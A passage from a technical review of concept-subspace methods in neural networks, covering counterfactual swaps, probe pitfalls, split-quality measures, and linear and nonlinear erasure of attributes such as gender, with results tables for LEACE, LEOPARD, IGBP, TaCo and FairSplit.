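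Whether leaving the remainder unchanged is a mistake depends on why the edit changed it. If the network encodes some of the new pronouns in the remainder, the swap misses part of the effect of gender. If the editor rephrased an unrelated sentence, the swap is arguably closer to the true effect than the edit is. Crowdworkers who edited restaurant reviews often had to rewrite much of the text, so both probably happened.

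Automatic edits can fail in simpler ways. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) shows a dictionary-based program turning a woman's "Bachelor of Science" into a man's "Spinster of Science". Lemberger and Saillenfest acknowledge that even swapping pronouns correctly leaves everything else associated with gender in place. For example, a biography may still mention a women's college after "she" becomes "he".

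A swap based on group averages also changes these associations. Lemberger and Saillenfest swapped the gender of GloVe word vectors and looked up the nearest word to each result. "King" became "queen" and "bridesmaids" became "groomsmen", but "dress" became "jersey" and "feminist" became "marxist". These examples show that the swap replaces a word with its typical counterpart, which may differ in more than gender. They don't show how often the method works, because Lemberger and Saillenfest chose the words for their obvious gender associations. If an edit and a swap give different results for a biography, one reason may be that the edit measures the effect of the gendered words alone, while the swap includes the effect of everything that usually comes with them.

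A third possibility is to change the attribute along with whatever it causes. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three datasets this way, about violence against nurses, diagnosing diseases and screening job applicants. They wrote equations for how each property of a person depends on the others and on random noise. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a text from the resulting properties, a short character sketch and an outline. For the counterfactual, they changed one property, used the same noise to recompute the properties that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write a new text from the same sketch and outline. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moved her from the psychiatric department to intensive care.

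Toker and colleagues argue that comparing explanations with human edits tests how well a method imitates human editing. Earlier research found that edits written by language models gave the best explanations on the restaurant reviews. On the new datasets, however, these edits had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method, which looked for similar texts using a network fine-tuned on the same prediction task. They tested LEACE deletion only on the disease data, where its error was 0.65, compared with 0.67 for model-written edits and 0.36 for matching.

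This result partly follows from the design. The language model edits a text without being told that, in this invented world, a nurse's gender affects her department. Matching has an advantage because it picks from texts that already follow the invented world's equations. For real biographies, nobody knows the equations, so we can't say which of the other details should change.

Toker and colleagues did not test any swaps, but the properties of the regression swap suggest that, with a linear classifier, it would correctly estimate the average effect of changing gender in the data about nurses. Nothing causes gender in these data, so the difference between the average scores of men and women equals that effect, including the part that comes through the department. The swap would misestimate the effect of changing the department, which depends on gender and race, because it would also pick up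 differences that gender and race had caused.

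## Does the concept part hold all of the concept and nothing else?

Comparing swapped representations with edited texts shows how well a swap works, but not why a swap fails. The remainder may still contain some of the concept, or the concept part may contain other information. Researchers measure what each part contains to distinguish these problems, but correlations between features make the measurements easy to misread.

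### When a correct split looks wrong

In the earlier made-up language, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Guerner and colleagues suppose that 70% of its verbs are "goes" and 30% are "walk", and that the representation has one coordinate for the verb and another for number. The number axis is the correct concept subspace, because moving along it turns "walk" into "walks" and changes nothing else. But the remainder contains the verb, so the number can still be predicted from the remainder.

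Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Here the remainder carries 0.88 bits of information about number, which is all the uncertainty there is about number. Lowering this to zero requires deleting the verb too. A test that requires an uninformative remainder would therefore reject the correct subspace and accept deleting the whole representation.

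In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that probes can mislead in the same way. They trained RoBERTa to detect contradictions between sentences, using only examples without negation words such as "no" and "never", so the network had no reason to encode negation. A probe for negation scored about 50% on data where negation and contradiction were uncorrelated. The probe did better as the correlation increased, because it could use the information about contradiction.

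Suppose that the task and the attribute each have two equally common values, and that the two labels agree in 80% of examples. A probe that can recover the task label perfectly will then predict the attribute with 80% accuracy, even after an ideal removal that leaves no trace of the attribute itself. A score of 50% would mean that the removal had destroyed task information too. But a score of 80% doesn't prove that the removal was complete.

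### Why probes pick up the wrong features

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use task features even when the attribute's own features are enough to predict the attribute perfectly. Their proof applies to classifiers that choose the boundary with the widest margin, such as SVMs.

Suppose the first coordinate encodes gender and the second encodes profession. The data consist of two women at (1,1) and (3,−1) and two men at (−1,−1) and (−3,1). A classifier that uses only the gender coordinate separates the women from the men, with the nearest points at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A classifier with weights (1,1) also separates them, and every point is 1.41 from its boundary. The SVM therefore chooses (1,1), which gives profession as much weight as gender. It does so even though profession is uncorrelated with the gender label across the four people, because the two go together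 among the people closest to the gender-only boundary.

INLP would now delete the direction (1,1). This changes a person's profession coordinate from p to (p − g)/2, where g is their gender coordinate. A frozen classifier that used only the profession coordinate now depends on gender. It used to give people at (3,1) and (−3,1) the same score of 1, but now it gives them −1 and 2. The next round of INLP deletes the only direction left.

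The difference between the group means is (4,0) in this example, which is the correct direction. The theorem covers methods that train a probe, so it doesn't apply to the cross-covariance. But if a larger share of the women than of the men had a positive profession coordinate, the difference between the means would tilt towards profession too.

To test INLP on real networks, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the attribute never varied. The classifiers could not learn to use the attribute, so removing it should not change their predictions. On the contradiction data, INLP reduced the frozen classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two sets of tweets, where the attributes were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. The deletion test in "Amnesic Probing" would have wrongly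 indicated that these classifiers relied on the attribute.

Stopping INLP early can also make a classifier rely more on the attribute. In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the attribute was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of examples. By the time task accuracy started to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a classifier that ignores the attribute, to check that the classifier still ignores it afterwards.

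They also propose a score for classifiers that doesn't depend on reading the attribute from the representation. It uses only the examples that go against the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. The score is |1 − a/a*|, where a is the classifier's accuracy on these examples and a* is the accuracy of a classifier known to ignore the attribute. Accuracies of 60% and 80%, for example, give a score of 0.25. In two tests on the artificial data, the score had correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 with the effect of changing the sentence length. It can show that a classifier still relies on the attribute, but not which part of the representation is responsible.

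Holstege and colleagues designed JSE partly in response to this problem. JSE assumes that the attribute and the task have perpendicular subspaces, but they argue that this need not hold exactly. A representation with hundreds of dimensions usually has room for two perpendicular subspaces that each predict most of their own label, even if the full subspaces overlap.

Swaps may suffer less from these problems than deletions do. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares the two directly and reports that swaps are more reliable at every layer. It concludes that the most serious limitations generally apply only to deletions.

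### Measuring information after breaking the correlation

Guerner and colleagues remove the correlation between the two parts before measuring the information, by pairing each remainder with concept parts from randomly chosen other texts, as in their swap. They measure the information with the language model's word probabilities instead of a probe.

In the made-up language, the remainder for "walk" is then paired with a singular concept part 70% of the time and a plural one 30% of the time. If the model uses the number axis correctly, it produces "walks" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. The remainder for "go" gives the same proportions of singular and plural, so the remainder no longer carries information about number. The concept part still determines the number, whichever verb it is paired with. The correct subspace therefore passes the test.

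Four ratios describe how good a split is. C is the concept, X is the next word, I is the information in ordinary representations, and I_q is the information after random pairing.

- Erasure is 1 − I_q(C; x⊥)/I(C; x). It equals 1 if the remainder reveals nothing about the concept.
- Encapsulation is I_q(C; x∥)/I(C; x). It equals 1 if the concept part reveals as much about the concept as the full representation does.
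- Containment is 1 − I_q(X; x∥ | C)/I(X; x | C). It equals 1 if the concept part is no help in predicting the next word once the concept is known. For example, it shouldn't help to choose between "goes" and "walks".
- Stability is I_q(X; x⊥ | C)/I(X; x | C). It equals 1 if the remainder is as useful as the full representation for choosing among words with the same concept value.

Guerner and colleagues calculated these ratios for subspaces found with LEACE. For the aspects of restaurant reviews, they added a prompt such as "The food was" to each review and measured whether the model continued with a positive or negative adjective. Their first attempts at erasure, without the prompt, had worked poorly.

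| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal number, GPT-2 Large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verbal number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Gender of French adjectives, GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mean, including review aspects | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

On average, the concept part holds only half of the information about the concept, and the remainder still holds about a third. Verbal number scores better than most review aspects on all four measures. Erasure for the review aspects ranges from 0.29 to 0.84.

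Guerner and colleagues can't tell whether LEACE picked up correlated features or whether the models encode these concepts nonlinearly. Correlation plays some part. For the review aspects, erasure usually scored much worse when they measured it without random pairing. In one case it scored 0.27 instead of 0.74, so most of what a probe could have read from that remainder was probably related information, such as the customer's opinion of another aspect. Each concept subspace had only one dimension, so a mean containment of 0.77 also suggests that concept features and other features are strongly correlated.

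The ratios are rough guides. The split with the highest erasure, 0.84, had an encapsulation of only 0.09. The remainder held 16% of the original information and the concept part 9%, so three quarters of it was in neither. Judged by erasure alone, this split would have been the most successful. In another case, the two parts added up to 121% of the original information. Random pairing creates representations that no text produces, and these can contain a different total amount of information from real ones. Guerner and colleagues would have liked to search for the subspace that scores best on their measures, but the calculation is intractable because it sums over all combinations of parts.

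### Four accuracies on three sets of data

Guerner and colleagues' measures require a model that predicts the next word. Naowarat and colleagues use probes instead, so they can study any network. Their four measures test for similar properties, but for each one there is a useless split that passes.

| Question | Measure in bits | Measure with probes | Useless split that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
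| Does the concept part hold the attribute? | Encapsulation | Retention: accuracy for the attribute on the concept part | V is the whole space |
| Is the attribute absent from the remainder? | Erasure | Leakage: accuracy for the attribute on the remainder | V is the whole space |
| Does the concept part hold nothing else? | Containment | Purity: error rate for another attribute on the concept part | V is a random direction |
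| Does the remainder keep everything else? | Stability | Interference: error rate for another attribute on the remainder | V is a random direction |

A good split has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests similar properties for concepts with many values, such as animals. It inserts points from the concept's subspace into a language model and checks whether the resulting text mentions only animals and includes many different ones.

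Naowarat and colleagues estimate the subspace on one set of data, train the probe on a second and test it on a third. Earlier studies often used the same data for the subspace and the probe, in which case LEACE guarantees that a linear probe cannot detect the concept. The three-way split tests whether the subspace also works for new examples.

They compared five ways of estimating the subspace: the weights of a logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the principal components of the group means, the columns of the cross-covariance, and LEACE. The table gives the results for gender in BERT's representations of the biographies, with occupation as the other attribute.

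| Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| LDA | 99.3% | 99.0% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Group means | 99.2% | 58.2% | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| Cross-covariance | 99.1% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Random | 60.3% | 99.1% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Ideal | 99.1% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25.3% |

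The random subspace scores perfectly on purity and interference, although it contains almost nothing about gender. Purity is an easy test here, because a single direction can hold little information about 28 occupations. The group means do slightly worse than the cross-covariance on both measures, probably because the group-means method doesn't subtract the overall mean and so deletes a second direction.

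LEACE's leakage of 58.6% is 5 points above guessing, so its guarantee does not fully hold for new biographies. LEACE's leakage rose to 68.5% in a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict occupations.

### More than one gender subspace

The subspaces from logistic regression and LEACE both retain gender completely, but one leaks almost everything and the other very little. So a probe can read gender from more than one direction, and "the gender direction" isn't well defined without further conditions. Naowarat and colleagues point out that this undermines research that describes a concept's geometry from a single subspace chosen for high retention. A different subspace with the same retention might have a different geometry.

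In the running example, the classifier's weight direction has higher retention than the horizontal axis (88% against 84%), but it also has higher leakage (65% against 50%).

LEACE gets the better figure on each measure. It replaces (2,1) with (0.5,1), so the part it removes is (1.5,0). In general, it removes (x₁ − 0.5x₂, 0), and the best classifier uses that same first coordinate. The group can therefore be identified from the removed part 88% of the time, and a linear probe can't detect it in the rest. Naowarat and colleagues' results show the same pattern. For every attribute and network they tabulate, LEACE's retention is within 0.1 points of LDA's, and its leakage is within 0.7 points of the cross-covariance's.

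The concept part of an orthogonal split can be a poor measure of gender even if deleting it works well. In the fine-tuned BERT, a probe could predict gender with 96.1% accuracy from the full representation and 95.9% from the part that LEACE removes, but only 72.9% from the orthogonal concept part. That part also contained a lot of information about occupation, with a purity of 54.1% compared with about 70% for LEACE. A purity of 70% means that a probe can predict occupation no better than by guessing. Fine-tuning had made occupations much easier to tell apart, and a person's position along the gender line evidently also depended on occupation.

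Erasing only one of two attributes and measuring the effect on the other can miss an overlap between them. In the original BERT, erasing gender with LEACE barely affected occupation, as the table shows, but erasing occupation raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Gender was also easy to read from the occupation subspaces. A probe misidentified it only 0.8% of the time in the subspace from the cross-covariance. A one-dimensional gender subspace is too small to reveal how much the two attributes overlap.

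### Purer directions and weaker prediction

One response to correlated attributes is to estimate their directions together. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, do this for image representations with a regression on all concept labels at once:

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀX/n.

The rows of Y are the centred labels of the n images, the rows of X are their centred representations, and α is a small penalty that stabilises the estimate. Each row of B is the average change in the representation associated with one concept when the other labelled concepts stay the same.

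Suppose being a woman shifts a representation by (1,0), being a nurse shifts it by (0,1), and half the people are women. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the mean representations of women and men differ by (1,0.6), which is 31 degrees from the direct effect of gender. With enough data and a negligible penalty, the joint regression recovers (1,0). But after we delete that direction, women and men still differ by 0.6 on average in the second coordinate, so a linear probe can still predict gender.

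Zhou and Gerych applied the method to 256 visual concepts, such as "red" and "round". The typical cosine similarity between two concept directions was 0.171 with group means and 0.111 with the joint regression. Training small networks to push the directions apart lowered it further to 0.057, but the directions became worse at detecting their own concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.868 compared with 0.907 for group means. Group-mean directions can include any correlated concept, which helps detection but makes them harder to interpret. The regression accounts only for labelled concepts, and here a language model supplied the labels.

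### Attributes with an open list of values

With two genders, every new biography has a gender that was already in the training data. For attributes such as a speaker's identity, new values keep appearing. Naowarat and colleagues tested this case with HuBERT, a network that represents short stretches of recorded speech. They looked for one subspace for the speaker and another for the phone, which was one of 39 speech sounds.

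In one experiment, the speaker subspace was estimated from recordings of 40 people, and the probe was trained and tested on 40 others. The probe identified the speaker from the full representation 79.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing. After the split with LEACE, retention was 48.9% and leakage was 54.4%, so the remainder revealed more about the speaker than the concept part did. When the subspace was estimated from the same 40 people as the probe, leakage fell to the level of guessing. The subspace had captured how the people used to estimate it differed from each other, rather than how speakers differ in general.

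Results were much better for phones, because the same 39 sounds appear in all three sets of data. Retention with LEACE was 82.6%, compared with 87.8% for the full representation, and leakage was 29.6%. A random subspace of about the same size retained 57.9%, so high retention alone does not show that a method has found a special subspace. For speakers, a random subspace retained only 7.5%.

Naowarat and colleagues then estimated the speaker subspace from 1,172 people and varied the number of dimensions. Purity and interference are both phone error rates. The phone error rate is 12.2% with the full representation and 92.2% with guessing.

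| Dimensions deleted | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% | 73.5% | 13.2% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |
| 768 (all) | 80.0% | 2.7% | 12.2% | 92.1% |

Using many more speakers improved the 40-dimensional subspace only moderately. With 500 dimensions, leakage was still more than twice the level of guessing, and a probe could also read the phone from the supposed speaker subspace about 70% of the time. Measuring only interference would have suggested that the deletion removed almost nothing but speaker identity, because HuBERT encodes phones redundantly and a probe could still read them from the other 268 dimensions with 83% accuracy.

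Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faces and languages, where any dataset contains only a sample of the possible values. They also found no layer of HuBERT in which 40 speakers were enough. Earlier layers had higher retention but also higher leakage.

### Learning the subspace on another dataset

Even with a fixed list of values, a subspace may work only for texts like those it was learned from. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2025) tested this by learning directions on one dataset and using them on another. They trained a logistic regression for each group and used its weights as that group's concept vector. They also tried concept bottleneck models, small networks with an intermediate layer that learns to predict the attribute.

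The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's texts that a method finds with the share of the method's positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The comments come from Jigsaw, a dataset for detecting abusive language.

| Test data | Concept vectors, same dataset | Concept vectors, other datasets | Bottleneck, same dataset | Bottleneck, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
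| Biographies | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Online comments | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The scores for biographies fall steeply, but part of the drop may come from the decision threshold rather than the direction. Most of the comments mention no protected group, so a classifier trained on them learns to predict "no" most of the time. Every biography has a gender label, so the same threshold would miss many of them even if the direction were right.

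The meaning of the labels also changed between datasets. Concept vectors for race, derived from texts that mention racial groups, scored only 0.08 on a set of tweets labeled by whether the author wrote in African American English. Both labels are about race, but there is little reason for a network to encode them along the same direction.

Schröder and colleagues also built directions from short lists of words for each group, so these directions don't depend on any dataset. They sometimes did as well as the learned directions, and they worked better for marginalised groups than for majority groups. The learned directions worked best for the groups with the most examples. No method gave convincing results without further adjustment.

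Such failures may occur because the networks encode these attributes nonlinearly. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, tested this with eight datasets and representations from eleven families of language models. They compared a linear classifier to a small neural network with one hidden layer. On average, the linear classifier was better by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This is evidence that linear methods can usually find as much in the full representation as nonlinear ones, but it doesn't show that a linear deletion removes everything a nonlinear classifier could use.

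They then repeated the transfer test with networks for which the nonlinear classifier had seemed useful, measuring the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. When they trained on the online comments, by far the largest dataset, the nonlinear classifier scored 0.116 higher than the linear one on other comments from that dataset and 0.050 higher on SBIC, a collection of hate speech. When they trained on SBIC instead, it scored 0.056 lower on SBIC itself and 0.144 lower on another hate speech dataset. The nonlinear classifier's extra flexibility therefore helped only when there was plenty of training data.

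They suspect that inconsistent labels are a large part of the problem. Annotators of the online comments marked every group a comment mentioned, while annotators of the hate speech datasets marked only the groups a text attacked. A friendly comment about women would therefore get a positive label under the first scheme and a negative label under the second, so a direction that fits the first set of labels well will make mistakes on the second.

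## What can a nonlinear classifier still read from the remainder?

Deleting the concept part gives the remainders the same mean in every group, which stops a linear probe. A nonlinear classifier can still use any other difference between the groups. In the version of the running example where the heights have variance 1 in group A and 4 in group B, points far from zero in either direction mostly belong to B. A rule that assigns points with |x₂| above 1.36 to B and the rest to A is right for 83% of group A and 50% of group B, or 66% overall. If the heights are normally distributed, no rule does better, because the two density curves cross at |x₂| = 1.36.

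This rule is a threshold on the squared height, which averages 1 in A and 4 in B. A neural network can compute features like squares. The remainder would hide the group from every classifier only if it had the same distribution in both groups, not just the same mean.

### Gender in debiased word vectors

Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that word vectors still contain gender information after a gender direction is removed. Words that had leaned male along that direction were still near each other, as were words that had leaned female, so a clustering algorithm could largely recover the two groups. The word "nurse", for example, can be equally close to "he" and "she" and still be near other stereotypically female occupations.

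In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) repeated Gonen and Goldberg's classification test on GloVe vectors with newer erasure methods. They trained a linear SVM and a nonlinear one, which can draw curved boundaries. After INLP, the linear SVM correctly identified a word's gender leaning 55.0% of the time, close to guessing, but the nonlinear SVM did so 94.4% of the time. After R-LACE, the figures were 53.8% and 92.5%.

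They also tested a kernel version of R-LACE, which removes the concept linearly from a much larger set of nonlinear features. The curved SVM still scored 96.2%. Kernel erasure protects only against classifiers that use the features it was built for, and its inventors had already found that it can fail when a classifier uses the same type of kernel with different settings.

The gap is just as wide for whole texts. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports that a small neural network predicted gender from BERT's representations of the biographies with 99.4% accuracy before linear erasure with LEACE and 98.6% after it.

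### LEOPARD: matching whole distributions

With LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger keep the orthogonal split but look for an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. They measure the difference between two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on a similarity between pairs of points, exp(−distance²/2σ²). This similarity is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The squared MMD is the average similarity within A, plus the average within B, minus twice the average between A and B. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

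For the heights with variances 1 and 4, and σ = 1, the squared MMD is 0.58 + 0.33 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.09. If we used the product of two heights as their similarity instead, the squared MMD would be zero, because it would compare only the means, which are equal.

LEOPARD works as follows:

1. Choose r, the number of dimensions to keep, and start with a d × r matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors.
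2. Replace each representation x with UUᵀx and compute the squared MMD between the groups. With more than two groups, add up the values for all pairs.
3. Adjust U by gradient descent to lower this sum plus a penalty, γ‖UᵀU − I‖², which keeps the columns close to perpendicular unit vectors.
4. After training, replace UUᵀ with the nearest true orthogonal projection of rank r, which the top r eigenvectors of UUᵀ provide.

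Training with only the MMD can leave a strong linear signal behind. A second version, Cascaded LEOPARD, therefore first deletes the usual (k − 1)-dimensional concept subspace and then runs the four steps on what is left. The combined map is still an orthogonal projection.

The table shows what happens to BERT's 768-dimensional representations of the biographies with the cascaded version. Neural networks made both predictions.

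| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (nothing deleted) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 767 (LEACE) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 600 | 86.3% | 76.7% |
| 400 | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

A neural network's accuracy at predicting gender falls to near chance only after LEOPARD removes more than 500 dimensions and occupation accuracy drops by at least 10 points. The earlier result that gender takes up a single dimension in BERT therefore holds only for linear classifiers.

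An orthogonal projection can only keep a direction or delete it, even if the groups differ only slightly along it, so having to delete 500 dimensions doesn't mean that gender fills them. In the example with unequal variances, making the means equal requires deleting the horizontal axis, and making the distributions equal then requires deleting the vertical axis too, which leaves nothing.

A concept part this large is hardly usable for explaining a classifier, because any information the classifier uses from the deleted dimensions would count as an effect of gender, including much of its information about occupations.

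The cascaded version is clearly better than the plain one. At 350 dimensions, it had 67.4% accuracy on gender and 72.7% on occupation. The plain version had to go down to 50 dimensions to reach a similar gender accuracy (69.0%), and its occupation accuracy was then only 67.9%.

LEOPARD did less damage to the GloVe vectors. When it kept 125 of the 300 dimensions, a neural network could tell male from female words only 51.8% of the time, compared with 96.3% after LEACE. The correlation between vector similarities and human judgements of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

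Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two methods that pass each representation through a trained neural network instead of projecting it. Whether projection works better seems to depend on the dataset. On the biographies, FaRM and KRaM left gender accuracies of 58.8% and 56.4% but lowered occupation accuracy to 55.6% and 51.4%, and LEOPARD with 150 dimensions was better on both measures. On tweets labelled by whether the author wrote in African American English, FaRM and KRaM did better. They reduced dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%, close to the original 75.8%. Even with only 15 of 300 dimensions, LEOPARD left dialect accuracy at 57.2% and sentiment accuracy at 70.2%.

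### IGBP: moving points onto a probe's boundary

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), the method that Iskander and colleagues propose, extends INLP to curved boundaries. INLP trains a linear probe and moves every point straight to the probe's boundary, where the probe can't tell the groups apart. IGBP does the same with a small neural network f, whose score is positive for one group and negative for the other. The gradient ∇f gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, so each point moves to

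x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖².

The procedure then trains a new probe on the moved points and repeats. If f is linear, the formula is exactly INLP's projection. The networks in the experiments are piecewise linear, so one step puts a point on the boundary as long as the point stays within the same linear piece.

With the unequal heights, the best probe's score is proportional to x₂² − 1.85, and the step moves a height h to (h + 1.85/h)/2. Heights of 1 and 2 move to 1.42 and 1.46, both close to the boundary at 1.36. A height of 0.2 overshoots to 4.7 because the score is almost flat there, and a later round has to correct it.

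The table shows results for BERT's representations of the biographies. The gap is the typical difference between men's and women's true-positive rates, in percentage points, and the last column shows the accuracy of a neural network that predicts gender.

| Method | Occupation accuracy | Gap | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.6 | 99.3% |
| INLP | 75.7% | 13.5 | 95.8% |
| R-LACE | 79.8% | 13.5 | 98.6% |
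| Kernel erasure | 78.2% | 13.7 | 97.4% |
| IGBP | 78.8% | 9.9 | 69.7% |

IGBP hid much more of the protected attribute from a neural network than the other methods did, and it lowered occupation accuracy by only one point. LEOPARD lowered it by about six points for roughly the same protection, although the two experiments used different probes and classifiers. On GloVe, IGBP lowered the nonlinear SVM's accuracy to 69.9%, which is a useful check because IGBP had trained against neural networks, not SVMs.

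A gender accuracy of 70% is still far above guessing, and there is no guarantee that another kind of classifier wouldn't do better. IGBP also doesn't split the representation into two fixed parts. The amount and direction of each move depend on the point, so there is no fixed subspace V and no remainder orthogonal to it. Treating a new text requires running its representation through every probe from training, in order.

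The more recent method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also depends on the functions its encoder is trained against. These are smooth "witness" functions used to detect traces of the attribute. If the encoder first trains for too long without the removal objective, its representations can become too complicated for smooth witnesses to constrain. Less smooth witnesses may then be necessary, but they can make the erasure worse. When task labels are available, the method adds a term that preserves task information.

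### TaCo: choosing among principal components

*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) finds a set of directions without gender labels, then uses the labels to decide which directions to delete. It decomposes the last-layer representations of a language model trained to predict occupations into 20 components, such as principal components. It also trains a neural network to predict gender from the representations, alongside the classifier that predicts occupation.

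They vary each component and measure how much of the variance in each classifier's output depends on that component, a quantity called the total Sobol index. They then rank the components by the ratio of importance for gender to importance for occupation, delete the highest-ranked ones, and train a new occupation classifier on the rest.

In tests with four language models, the versions based on principal components and on singular value decomposition hid gender from a two-layer network better than INLP, R-LACE and LEACE did, with a similar loss of occupation accuracy. Jourdan and colleagues also trained a model on biographies without explicit gender words. Removing those words doesn't hide gender well either, since RoBERTa can predict it from such biographies with 90% accuracy, compared with 99% from the full text.

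They argue that no model, however powerful, can recover the deleted information. This is true of the deleted components, but the remaining ones can also contain information about gender. They acknowledge that some components carry information about both gender and occupation.

With principal components, TaCo is an orthogonal projection that keeps at most 19 dimensions, since the decomposition discards everything outside the top 20 before any ranking. So it deletes more dimensions than LEOPARD usually does. It still loses little occupation accuracy because its language models had been trained on occupations, which concentrates the information relevant to this task in a few directions. BERT had no such training in the LEOPARD experiments, and projecting its representations to 50 dimensions lowered occupation accuracy by 26 points.

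### FairSplit: training the network and the split together

All the methods so far work on fixed representations. *FairSplit* also trains the network. Its mask of ones and zeros can only project onto coordinate axes, but this is not much of a restriction because the network can learn to put the attribute where the split will remove it.

The training objective has three parts:

- The ordinary classification loss, computed from the fair coordinates alone.
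- A compression loss. In the fair coordinates it pulls examples of the same task class together, and in the sensitive coordinates it pulls members of the same group together.
- A dependence penalty, which lowers the statistical dependence between the fair coordinates and the attribute and raises it for the sensitive coordinates.

The penalty uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is related to the MMD. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

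A mask can't be learned by gradient descent, so training alternates between updating the network and updating the mask. For coordinate j, let V_y be its variance within task classes and V_s its variance within groups. The mask value is

b_j = V_s/(V_y + V_s).

The algorithm smooths this value over time and rounds it to 0 or 1. A coordinate with V_y = 1 and V_s = 3 has a value of 0.75 and goes to the fair part, because a person's class predicts the coordinate better than their group does.

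*FairSplit* proves a bound for classifiers that are linear in the fair coordinates. The gap is the largest distance between two groups' average scores, and

gap ≤ c · B · √(K·d_f) · √HSIC.

Here d_f is the number of fair coordinates, K is the number of scores, B is the largest weight in absolute value, and c is a constant that grows when one group is very small. HSIC uses linear kernels here, so it is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance between the fair coordinates and the one-hot labels. The bound therefore extends linear guardedness to the case where the cross-covariance is small but not zero.

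In the running example, c is 2.83 for two equal groups. For the classifier x₁ + 2x₂ with both coordinates in the fair part, the bound is 2.83 × 2 × 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 5.7, and the actual gap is 2. Masking the first coordinate makes the cross-covariance zero, so the bound and the gap both become zero. Like guardedness, the bound applies to average scores, not to decisions. In trained networks, the bound was between 2 and 14 times the actual gap.

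The table compares FairSplit with ordinary training. The gap here is the largest difference between groups in how often the classifier predicts a class, in percentage points. Performance is average precision (a summary of precision at every threshold) or, for UTKFace, the F1 score. The table includes only settings that kept at least 95% of the ordinary network's performance on validation data.

| Dataset: task and attribute | Gap, ordinary | Gap, FairSplit | Performance, ordinary | Performance, FairSplit |
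|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: "attractive", gender | 52.8 | 18.3 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Adult: income above $50,000, gender | 19.4 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 72.9 |
| UTKFace: age group, race | 27.9 | 12.6 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| COMPAS: reoffending, gender and age | 35.2 | 16.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 |

On CelebA, FairSplit's lead is modest, since the best competing method left a gap of 20.4. On Adult, another method did slightly better than FairSplit, with a gap of 0.7. FairSplit's clearest advantage on Adult was in true-positive rates, where it left a gap of 8.2 points between men and women. Ordinary training left a gap of 9.3 points, and the other fairness methods left gaps of 22 to 34 points.

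Most of the improvement on CelebA came from the dependence penalty rather than the split. Applying the penalty to the whole representation, without a mask, reduced the gap from 52.8 to 26.6. Adding the mask reduced it to 22.2, and adding the losses on the sensitive coordinates reduced it to 18.3. The method needs accurate attribute labels during training. When 30% of them were wrong, the gap went back up to 53.1.

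The probes show that little of this depends on hiding the attribute. The next table gives their balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over groups) on the representation each classifier receives.

| Dataset | Guessing | Linear probe, ordinary | Linear probe, FairSplit | Neural probe, ordinary | Neural probe, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50% | 71.7% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| UTKFace | 33% | 69.4% | 48.9% | 68.2% | 60.6% |
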